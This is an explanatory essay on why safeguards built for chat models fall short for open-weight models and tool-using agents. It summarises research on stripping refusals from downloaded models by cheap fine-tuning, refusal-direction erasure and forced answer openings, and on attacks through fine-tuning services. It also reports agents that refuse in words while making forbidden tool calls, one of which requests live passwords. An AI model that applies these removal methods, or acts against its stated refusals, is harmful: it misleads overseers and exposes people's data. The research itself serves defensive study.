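# How changes in AI models outdated safeguards built for chat models

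## The safeguards built for chat models and what they assumed

AI safeguards are measures meant to stop an AI model from causing or assisting harm. Developers built the first widely used safeguards for chat models, which are large language models adapted to hold a conversation. A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The American company OpenAI made the chat format familiar when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A person typed a request, and the model, running on servers the company controlled, answered in text.

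From then until 2024, developers relied on largely the same safeguards. They trained models to refuse harmful requests, filtered inputs and outputs, placed standing instructions before each conversation, and counted refusals to check the result. People can download some of today's models, and many now operate other software, take in images and sound, or write out long reasoning before they answer. The older safeguards remain in use, and governments have written some of them into rules, so it matters which features of the 2022 chatbot those safeguards depended on.

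### Refusal training

Refusal training means training a model to decline harmful requests. A language model that has had only its initial training continues whatever text it gets, harmful or not. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that OpenAI reused, with small differences, for ChatGPT. First, hired labelers write good answers to a set of prompts (the texts that users send to a model), and the developer fine-tunes the model on them, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Labelers then rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, is trained to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers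 that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used 40 contractors and roughly 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts for the three steps.

That procedure produces refusals only if people choose to reward them. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, another American developer, had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at every turn. Some workers asked for help and picked the better reply. Others tried to provoke the model, for instance into helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply so that training could steer the model away from it. Training on both sets of choices encouraged the model to refuse harmful requests politely. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers kept the human judgements of helpfulness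 but used an AI model to judge harmlessness.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a finer-grained safeguard that OpenAI added for GPT-4. An automatic grader used a written rubric to classify each answer, for example as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, harmful content, or a safe reply that did not refuse. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing prompts that plainly asked for harm and for answering prompts known to be safe. The reward for answering was necessary because an early version of GPT-4 refused too often. For example, it would not tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes.

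As a result, refusal is a learned tendency spread across the model's parameters, with no separate part that produces it.

### Classifiers

A classifier here is a separate model that labels a request, an answer or an action as harmful or harmless. OpenAI offered one to developers as its Moderation endpoint, a service that programs could call over the internet. SiliconANGLE reported the launch on 10 August 2022. Markov, Zhang and colleagues described the classifier in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022). It scores text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with extra scores for the most severe forms of some of these. They trained it partly on samples of OpenAI's own traffic, because models trained on public datasets did badly on what users actually sent. Whoever runs the product decides what happens after a high score.

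Meta released its own classifier, Llama Guard, in December 2023. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats judging the user and judging the model as separate tasks, because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The classifier takes a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", along with any violated categories.

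### System prompts

A system prompt is text that a chatbot's operator places before the conversation and that the model treats as standing instructions. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) reproduces Meta's default prompt for Llama 2-Chat, which includes the sentence "Always answer as helpfully as possible, while being safe" and a list of the kinds of content to avoid. This safeguard is the easiest to set up, since it needs no training and anyone can rewrite it in a minute.

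Safety prompts complicate claims about how safe a model is. According to *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), Meta used a safety prompt when it ran the safety evaluations in its Llama 2 paper, and later released that prompt as the default. The published results therefore describe the model together with its prompt. The French developer Mistral let users decide whether to turn on a similar prompt, using a single setting in the code.

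### Tests that count refusals

Developers test these safeguards by sending the model harmful requests and measuring its refusal rate, the share of test requests it declines. A careful test also includes harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. It also includes jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model do what it was trained to refuse.

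Safety tests varied in the details. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, had human raters look for safety violations in answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. OpenAI measured how often GPT-4 behaved wrongly on disallowed prompts. It also used one safeguard to grade another by measuring how often the Moderation endpoint flagged GPT-4's answers. Both developers tested text, as do the overwhelming majority of the 210 safety benchmarks in a survey cited by Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) in *Mind the GAP*.

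### One request, layer by layer

Suppose that in 2023 someone asks a hosted chatbot how to make a dangerous chemical from kitchen supplies. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* includes a similar example.

The developer ran the refusal test before release, using requests similar to this user's. A bad result would have been grounds to train the model further or withhold it. The system prompt is also in place. It makes a refusal somewhat more likely but doesn't inspect anything.

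An input classifier takes the text of the request and returns a label or score, which the company's software can use to block the request or warn the user. The result depends heavily on the classifier's list of categories. A politely worded chemistry question fits none of the five categories that Markov and colleagues used in 2022, but Llama Guard has a category for illegal weapons that explicitly includes chemical weapons.

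If the request passes, the model receives it with the system prompt, and refusal training is the next safeguard. OpenAI prints two replies to its version of the question. An early GPT-4 gave the steps, and the release version apologised and declined. If the release version had complied, an output classifier would still have received the answer, and the company could have withheld it. Safeguards also apply to the user's account. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists the responses as a warning, a blocked reply, a bar on sharing the chat and, for egregious behaviour, a ban.

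Each layer can catch what another misses. The International AI Safety Report compares this arrangement to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it warned that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions and that the filter would block some safe content and miss some unsafe content. Those failures occur under the conditions the safeguards were built for, and a developer can work on them with more training data or a better classifier, but it is a different problem when those conditions no longer hold.

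### The four assumptions

The designers assumed that the harm lies in text. Bai and colleagues asked their crowdworkers to seek help with "purely text-based tasks", and OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* describes a service that assesses "a text input". This was reasonable for a chatbot because dangerous instructions hurt nobody until a person reads them and acts, which leaves time to filter or ignore the text.

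They also assumed that a single exchange shows the user's intent, and they normally judged one message or one reply at a time. To build the training data for Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took conversations that Anthropic had collected, kept only the first human message of each and generated a new reply. The finished set held 13,997 prompts and responses. There were exceptions to this assumption. Llama Guard accepts longer conversations as input, the Llama 2 test included prompts of several turns, and OpenAI acted against users who repeatedly sent forbidden requests.

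Chat-model safeguards also assume that the company runs both the model and its filters, since it blocks requests, withholds answers and closes accounts on its own servers. OpenAI provided the Moderation endpoint free for content generated through its own service and said that the endpoint did not support monitoring traffic from elsewhere.

The last assumption is that the visible answer is everything the model produces. Output classifiers label the answer, human raters read it, and refusal tests count answers. Hardly anybody would have thought to write this assumption down in 2022, because an ordinary chat model produced nothing else to look at.

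### What removed them, and when

The changes came within about a year and a half of one another, starting less than seven months after ChatGPT.

- 13 June 2023, function calling. OpenAI let developers connect its models to other programs through tool calls, structured commands by which a model acts on another program. In OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), a request to email Anya about coffee becomes a command to send an email. The model only names the command, as the programmer Simon Willison (2023) explained that day, and the developer's own code carries it out and passes back the result. Harm could now lie in an action. OpenAI warned in the same announcement that text returned by a tool might steer the model into unintended actions, and advised developers to ask users for confirmation before any step with real-world effects.

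- 18 July 2023, downloadable chat models. Meta released Llama 2-Chat, as Axios reported in *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023). It is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so the company no longer necessarily runs the model or its filters. Other open-weight models existed already, but Touvron and colleagues considered none of them a suitable substitute for products like ChatGPT. In *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023), Meta counted more than 150,000 download requests in the first week.

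- 25 September 2023, image input. Paying ChatGPT users began to get the ability to send photographs and to speak, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023). A speech recogniser first turned the voice into text, which left a text filter something to work on. A photograph offered no such transcript, so the request itself no longer had to be text.

- 12 September 2024, reasoning models. These are models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the intermediate text is the reasoning trace. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the model o1, the company chose to hide the raw trace from users and show a summary. It also said that it could not train the trace to comply with its policies if it wanted to use the trace for monitoring. The visible answer had become only part of the output.

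- 22 October 2024 and 23 January 2025, agents. An agent is a model that pursues a task over several steps using tool calls. Anthropic opened a test version of a model that operates a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing, and in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) it mentioned tasks of dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps. Three months later came OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), about an agent with its own web browser. One exchange now said little about where a task was going. Both companies added safeguards for the purpose, Anthropic new classifiers and OpenAI a monitor model that can pause the task.

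### Incomplete, inapplicable, and the shelf life of a rule

When an assumption fails, a safeguard built on it can go wrong in two ways, and the remedies differ.

A safeguard becomes incomplete when it still works on what it inspects, but harm can now come through something it doesn't inspect. For example, a filter that scores typed requests stays just as accurate on typed text once users can send images, but it misses a photograph of a handwritten request. The usual remedy is to widen the safeguard. OpenAI did this for images, and *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) evaluates its later moderation model, which takes both images and text.

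A safeguard stops applying when the thing it was built to act on no longer exists, or when the user can remove the safeguard. For example, users cannot change Llama 2-Chat's default system prompt when the model runs on a company's server, but anyone who runs the downloaded model at home can delete the prompt. Rewording it cannot prevent this, so any protection would have to come from somewhere else.

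Either failure is an engineering problem for a developer that notices it in time, but it is harder for a regulator to deal with. A prescribed safeguard is a specific safeguard that a law, standard or regulator tells developers to use, such as the minimum refusal rate that China's generative AI standard sets on a bank of test questions. The wording does not change until somebody amends it. The safeguard's shelf life is how long it, as written, keeps preventing the harm it was adopted for, which can be much shorter than the time the rule stays in force.

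Suppose a regulator had ordered every chatbot to run a text filter in August 2022, when OpenAI launched its moderation endpoint. The order would have become outdated after about thirteen months for harmful requests that users can send as pictures, but it would still be useful today for requests typed into a hosted chatbot. A safeguard's shelf life therefore has to be stated for a particular harm and route, and a single safeguard may have several.

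## Open-weight models: refusal training that users can remove

A company that hosts a chatbot decides which version of the model runs and which filters run beside it. When Meta released Llama 2-Chat for download in July 2023, anyone with the files could make both decisions. Refusal training is part of the model's parameters, so a downloaded copy still declined harmful requests much as a hosted one would. By October, researchers had shown that users could remove this behavior with little effort. Their methods and most later ones work because refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge but doesn't remove the knowledge.

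### Why refusals come off

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured the knowledge and behaviour of Llama 3 models separately. They tested knowledge with a multiple-choice exam on subjects relevant to weapons, using questions harmless enough that models rarely refuse them, and tested behaviour with openly dangerous requests about biological weapons. The intact models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. After the researchers removed the refusals, compliance rose to as much as 95%. Exam scores barely changed, so the intact models already had the knowledge.

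Refusals are easy to strip partly because they depend so heavily on the first words of an answer. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. After an apology, the likeliest continuation is more refusal. After a cheerful agreement, it is the thing the user asked for. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, put numbers on this by controlling how Llama 3 8B began its answers to 300 harmful prompts. They split the chance of a harmful answer into two parts:

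P(harmful) = P(refuses first) × P(harmful, given a refusal first) + P(doesn't refuse first) × P(harmful, given no refusal first)

Without intervention, the model began with a refusal 91% of the time and gave a harmful answer 8.7% of the time. Forcing it to begin with a refusal lowered the rate of harmful answers to 3.7%, while forcing it to begin without one raised the rate to 87%. Almost all of the protection therefore depends on the opening words, which anyone running the model can write for it.

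Users can also remove refusals by changing the model's internal activity. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, finds a direction in this space by drawing a line from the average point for harmless instructions to the average point for harmful ones. When the researchers erased that direction from the model's activity, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to answer them. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Erasing it, which hobbyists call "abliteration", requires no training.

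Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. It finds a distinct direction for each, although pushing a model along any of them has much the same effect. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model can still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed the refusal. This fits well with the picture of refusal training as a thin layer. The simplification is still good enough for an attacker, as the tests below show.

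### Filters outside the model

Classifiers are even easier to remove because they are separate from the model. The company's software calls them, but someone who downloads the model and writes their own software can leave them out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says such filters are well worth releasing alongside open models, but describes them as trivial to disable. Any safeguard shipped with the weights, including the keyword module that Chinese rules require for on-device models, works only while whoever controls the machine leaves it in place. Account bans don't work either, because people who run the model themselves don't need an account.

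The developer also can't withdraw a flawed model once people have downloaded its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI can stop distributing the model, but it can't change or delete the copies people already have.

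External classifiers are inapplicable, in the sense defined earlier, to a model that users run themselves. It is less clear whether refusal training is also inapplicable, because removing it takes some work. Since 2023, researchers have been studying how much work it takes.

### The falling cost of removal

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed nearly all refusals from the largest model Meta had released in the series. They used LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. The project ran on one graphics processor and cost less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions (95%), and the altered one refused 5. The altered model was no less capable, scoring 63% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 62%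 for the original. The researchers did not release their dataset or the altered model.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) needed much less data in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for under 20 cents. On 330 harmful test instructions, the share of answers that an AI judge rated maximally harmful rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For the smallest Llama 2-Chat model, the share rose from 0.3% to 50% with 10 examples, and to 80% with 100. Meta and OpenAI had used very large numbers of examples in the training that this fine-tuning undid.

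Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, which the researchers found more worrying in one respect because users can do it by accident. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and the Llama model's rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

*Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the refusals from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. It puts the computing time for such removal at hundreds of hours in 2022 and tens of hours in 2023. The result fits in a file of under 100 megabytes, which other people can download and attach to their own copy of the model. I think this matters more than the low price, because only one person needs the skill to remove the refusals.

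Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. They also report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Refusal training in Llama 2-Chat therefore lasted about three months against users who wanted to remove it. Later developers knew this when they released their models, which raises the question of whether refusal training in newer models is harder to remove.

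### Twenty-one models, nine attacks

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks, most of them forms of fine-tuning. For each pair of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 settings. The researchers kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. This limit excludes models too impaired by the attack to be much use to a criminal. Without it, one Qwen model counted as harmful even though its knowledge score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

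They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully it complied and how specific and convincing it was. All 21 models exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack, and the ordinary models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the list includes base models, which have had only their initial training and so have little refusal behaviour to lose, and a Mistral chat model that scored 0.64 before any attack. But five versions of Llama 3 8B with extra defences also exceeded 0.74. Smaller trials on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters gave scores between 0.86 and 0.93, so size offers no obvious protection.

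How much removing refusals damages a model's other abilities depends on the method. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compared two methods on six models. Fine-tuning on data with a small share of harmful examples reduced the models' performance on seven ordinary benchmarks by 13.4%, while erasing the refusal direction reduced it by 2.2%. Each method was better at removing refusals on three of the six models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, originally refused 98.4% of harmful requests, but refused 24.9% after fine-tuning and 9.9% after the erasure. A reasoning version of Qwen3 4B resisted the erasure fairly well, with its refusal rate falling only from 81.2% to 70.6%.

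### Fine-tuning services for closed models

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them its parameters. The customer uploads examples, the company trains the model on its own servers, and the customer gets access to the result. This falls between open-weight and ordinary closed models, because the customer can change the model's behaviour but the company still sees the training data and runs the model.

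The companies screen the data for harmful material, but the screening hasn't been enough. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The four models had refused almost all harmful requests before fine-tuning, but afterwards they all had harmfulness scores above 80%.

*No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan, Puri and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes a subtler attack. Earlier attacks with harmless data mostly worked by making the model less likely to open with a refusal. A provider can block those by having the original model write the first few words of every answer. The new attack instead uses harmless questions to train the model to refuse first and then answer anyway. In the formula above, this raises the chance of a harmful answer given an opening refusal, from 3.7% to 65%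 on Llama 3 8B. On commercial services, the attack took about 1,000 examples and $85. It raised GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers from 8.6% to 57% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 1.3% to 72%. OpenAI paid the researchers a $2,000 bounty, and Anthropic acknowledged the vulnerability.

Still, some of the providers' defences worked. According to the 2025 version of the paper, OpenAI's service rejected an openly harmful dataset, and GPT-4o gave fewer harmful answers after three older attacks than before them, perhaps because OpenAI moderates fine-tuned models more strictly. Murphy and colleagues say that a simple filter on the model's answers would have stopped their own attack. Such a filter would not reliably stop the newer attack. Open models guarded by Llama Guard still produced harmful answers 31% to 47% of the time, probably because the answers opened with a refusal, which misled the classifier.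 A provider that learns of a gap in its safeguards can close it for every customer the same day, but a developer cannot do this for a model people have already downloaded.

### Training models to resist tampering

If the developer can't intervene after release, the protection has to be in the parameters and survive changes to them. Tamper-resistant training is meant to provide this. The best-known method, TAR, simulates attacks during training. In each round, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the next such attack will achieve less. Ordinary refusal training minimises some measure of harm L(θ), where θ is the model's parameters, while TAR minimises the harm after an attack, L(a(θ)), averaged over a set of simulated attacks a, with a further term to preserve ordinary abilities. Another method, SEAM,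 arranges the parameters so that any training step towards better harmful answers also makes the model's answers worse in general.

Both methods take fine-tuning as the threat. In May 2026 Kuo, Smith and Yadav, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried them against attackers who don't fine-tune. They either erased the refusal direction, started the model's answer for it, or did both. Across several models and three standard sets of harmful requests, attack success rates went from below 10%, with one exception, to between 16% and 96%. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B before and after the erasure:

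| Extra defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

The exception is the TAR model on HarmBench, which already gave harmful answers 29% of the time before any attack. TAR otherwise looks much sturdier than the other defence, but the paper's figures for it vary. In another table, the rates are 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench for what appears to be the same search, and in a separate experiment with BeaverTails the rate was 83%. The rates also somewhat overstate the attack's success, because the researchers tried up to 96 variants of the erasure and counted a request as answered if any variant worked. Ten well-chosen variants achieved about 85% of the full effect, so the overstatement is smaller than 96 attempts might suggest.

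In the same experiments, the model defended with TAR also scored lower on MMLU, at 47% against 68% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues found a similar drop in the version that TAR's developers had released, although part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format. They also built seven defences and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks. Against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, one defence cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. These methods may therefore be useful against careless or accidental tampering.

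Kuo and colleagues also propose a defense that simulates erasure during training, as TAR does with fine-tuning. Combined with TAR on Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered attack success rates from 77% to 43% for fine-tuning and from 99% to 67% for erasure. This is progress, but erasure costs nothing and still works about two-thirds of the time. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If so, the realistic aim is to make removal expensive, but so far it has become cheaper.

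### Leaving dangerous material out of training

All the defences above guard knowledge that the model still has. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it, by filtering the text used in initial training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) is the main evidence that this can work. As Casper and colleagues summarise it (O'Brien is an author of both), filtering substantially reduced what a model knew about biological threats, and the filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The filter also removed many harmless documents.

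Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They conclude from the literature that filtering works when it removes a whole scientific field, but works poorly for niche topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. A more basic limit is that a user can supply a document containing the information that was filtered out, and the model can read it.

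Hacking may be harder to filter than biology, because attacking and defending computers take much the same skills. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit a dangerous ability so closely tied to a useful one.

Changes to the training text can also make refusals harder to erase. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of one small model that differed only in their safety training. Filtering the training text didn't help much on its own once the researchers erased the refusal direction. The version that held up best combined filtering with rewriting unsafe passages as cautionary ones, tagging harmful text, and adding examples of refusals. This ranking of measures is suggestive at best, because the study used only 50 harmful prompts per model and its erasure had no effect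 on a Qwen3 model, although Halloran's version of the attack weakened that family considerably.

### Testing the stripped model

A released model may lose its refusals within days, so a developer can assume it will and test the model without them. Dombrowski and colleagues built their toolkit for this. It removes a model's refusals, then multiplies the share of dangerous requests the model complies with by its accuracy on the weapons-related exam. A model that gets 85% of the exam right and complies with 4% of requests scores about 0.03. At 95% compliance, the same model scores about 0.81. The researchers call the difference between the two scores the safety gap.

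In the Llama 3 family, larger models scored higher once their refusals were removed, which widened the gap between them and the intact models. Most intact models scored below 0.05 regardless of size because refusals hid the growing knowledge, so a refusal test would have rated the largest model about as safe as the smallest. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is crude, since a model that passes a multiple-choice exam may still give poor instructions. They also found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models this way.

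Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The fine-tuned version was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already released and had rated below its threshold for high risk.

A test like this shows developers what they would be releasing, at the last point when they can still decide not to, but it prevents nothing by itself. Its result can also become outdated, because the test covers only the tampering methods and tools available at the time, while the model stays in circulation and the methods improve.

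### What refusal training still does

Most of these results concern people who set out to remove refusals. A chat model used as downloaded still declines most dangerous requests, which offers some protection when the user is a teenager in distress or someone who is just curious. A company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can add further protection by putting classifiers around it, as OpenAI does with its own models.

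Developers who adapt an open model for a harmless purpose are the most likely to lose its refusals without noticing. Qi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for high school students, whose developer trusts the original safety training and doesn't notice that fine-tuning has weakened it. Mixing examples of refusals into the new training data helps. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on the Alpaca data, this cut the rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to roughly 20%, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning. A developer who wants to keep the refusals therefore has to test for them again after every change to the model.

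## Tool-using agents: refusing in words while acting

When a company hosts a model and doesn't let users change its parameters, they can't remove its refusal training. But since June 2023, hosted models have also been able to issue tool calls, which can do harm without any harmful text. Developers had rewarded models for refusing in words because chat models produced only text. Nobody knew whether models trained this way would also refuse to make harmful tool calls.

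### Early signs in 2024

In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) gave the same models 100 harmful requests in two forms. For example, they asked a model in a chat to write an email persuading someone to share their social security number, then gave the same model a web browser and asked it to write the email to a particular address. They built imitation websites for most of the tasks so that nothing would reach real people.

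*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, tested models on 100 harmful requests, both as chatbots and as browser agents. With no jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the requests as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. GPT-4 Turbo went from 8% to 67%. Other models changed less, including Claude 3 Opus (2% to 11%) and o1-preview (4% to 13%). After people reworded the requests to get around refusals, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of them and the o1-preview agent 63.

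*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 110 openly malicious tasks, such as finding a forger on the dark web and ordering a fake passport, and gave them simulated tools for carrying out the tasks. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the tasks and earned 82.2% of the points available for completing them. GPT-4o refused 48.9%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2% and Llama 3.1 405B 88.3%. Adding a short instruction to refuse harmful requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate to 82.6%.

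*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) also describes a web agent that failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, all of which the same model had refused when it had no tools.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also noticed that an agent sometimes refused only after it had used several tools. They scored refusals and harm separately, so their results don't show how often both occurred in the same run. An agent that refuses half of its tasks and completes half might complete only the tasks it doesn't refuse, or it might often refuse and complete the same task.

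### Mind the GAP

Cartagena and Teixeira counted the runs in which a model refused a request in words but acted on it anyway. In February 2026 they tested three American models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) and three Chinese ones (GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2). Each model worked as an assistant in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. For each field it had four or five simulated tools, some of which gave access to sensitive data.

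For each field, the researchers wrote seven requests that the assistant should decline. Most used a jailbreak, such as an invented emergency or a user posing as a senior official, but some simply asked for restricted data. They also wrote two legitimate requests per field as a control. Each request came in two versions, one that named the tool to use and one that described only the goal.

The researchers also varied the system prompt. The neutral version told the model to use the available tools to help the user. A safety version also told it to check that each action was authorised and, if it refused, to explain why instead of calling tools. Another told it to call tools proactively. They ran every combination three times in each of three settings: without monitoring, with silent monitoring, and with software that blocked forbidden calls. This gave 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 of them on requests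 the models should have declined.

Fixed rules determined whether a tool call was forbidden, so the result did not depend on another AI model's judgement. An attempted call counted even if the software blocked it. A final answer counted as a refusal if it matched a text pattern such as "I cannot" and revealed none of the personal data planted in the tools.

The table gives the share of runs with no forbidden call, counting only requests the models should have declined. The last column leaves out runs in which the model used no tools.

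| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt | Neutral prompt, runs with a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 14% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 11% |

### Three figures for one model

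GPT-5.2 under the tool-encouraging prompt had the widest gap between words and actions. It made no forbidden call in 16% of about 750 runs. It refused in its final text in 266 runs, but in 211 of those (79.3% of refusals and 28% of all runs) it had also made a forbidden call.

A hospital or a bank can see from the 16% figure how often the agent did not access its restricted data. In most of the other runs, GPT-5.2 did not refuse. It made a forbidden call and then put personal data in its answer in 54% of all runs.

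The 28% is the share of runs that a test of the text alone would wrongly count as safe. Such a test would give a refusal rate of about 35%, although only about 7% of the runs contained a refusal and no forbidden call. The 28% figure is not useful as a safety score, because a model that never refused would score 0%, the best possible result.

Under this prompt, GPT-5.2 did not leave the data alone in 79.3% of the cases where it refused in words, so a refusal alone was not good evidence that it had done so. The rate was 7.2% for Claude and 34.3% for Grok. The safety prompt lowered the rates to between 1.0% and 31.3%, depending on the model.

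Even with the safety prompt, models both refused in words and made a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the runs with that prompt. This happened with every model. Nearly half of these runs were in the legal field, where words like "privilege" and "confidentiality" seem to trigger a written refusal without stopping the call.

A model that refuses after making a forbidden call may have looked up a record, recognised it as private and withheld it from the user. The scoring can't distinguish this from a model that says no while doing what the user asked. Cartagena and Teixeira count the call itself as the violation. This standard is strict for a query whose result the model withholds, but reasonable for a payment or a deletion, which a later refusal doesn't undo.

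In one of the stranger logged cases, Claude identified the prompt as a jailbreak in its reasoning trace and listed reasons not to comply. It then reasoned that the tools had their own access controls, and requested four passwords and keys for live systems. The blocking software was on in that run and stopped the calls. In some of GPT-5.2's runs, the text replaced private details with "[REDACTED]" but the tool call included the real ones.

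The blocking software reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points under the neutral prompt. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls. This isn't surprising, since a model received no sign of the software until a call failed.

### Caution or reluctance to use tools

Claude's lead in the table is hard to interpret because Claude used no tools in 74% of runs under the neutral prompt, compared with 7% for DeepSeek, and a model that uses no tools can't make a forbidden call. Among runs with at least one tool call, the six models fall between 11% and 24%, instead of between 21% and 80%. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools and is little evidence of better judgement.

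The tool-encouraging prompt raised DeepSeek's share of runs without a forbidden call from 21% to 50%, which looks like a large improvement in safety. But a run with no tool calls can't contain a forbidden one, and for unknown reasons the prompt also raised the share of those runs from 7% to 35%. Among runs with at least one tool call, the share without a forbidden call rose only from 14% to 22%.

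But the adjustment probably goes too far in Claude's case. The models should have declined these requests, so using no tools was often the right response, and excluding runs without tool calls removes the successful refusals. In most of the fields, any call to a tool that accessed sensitive data also counted as forbidden, so any model that used tools was likely to score low.

Comparing harmful requests with harmless ones is a better way to tell caution about harm from a general reluctance to use tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gave models a tool that fetches web pages and paired the same web address with either a harmful request or a request to summarise the page. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller relative of the Claude model above, called the tool for 94.6% of the harmless requests and 21.3% of the harmful ones, so that model, at least, was responding to the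 harm.

### Behavior Beyond Text

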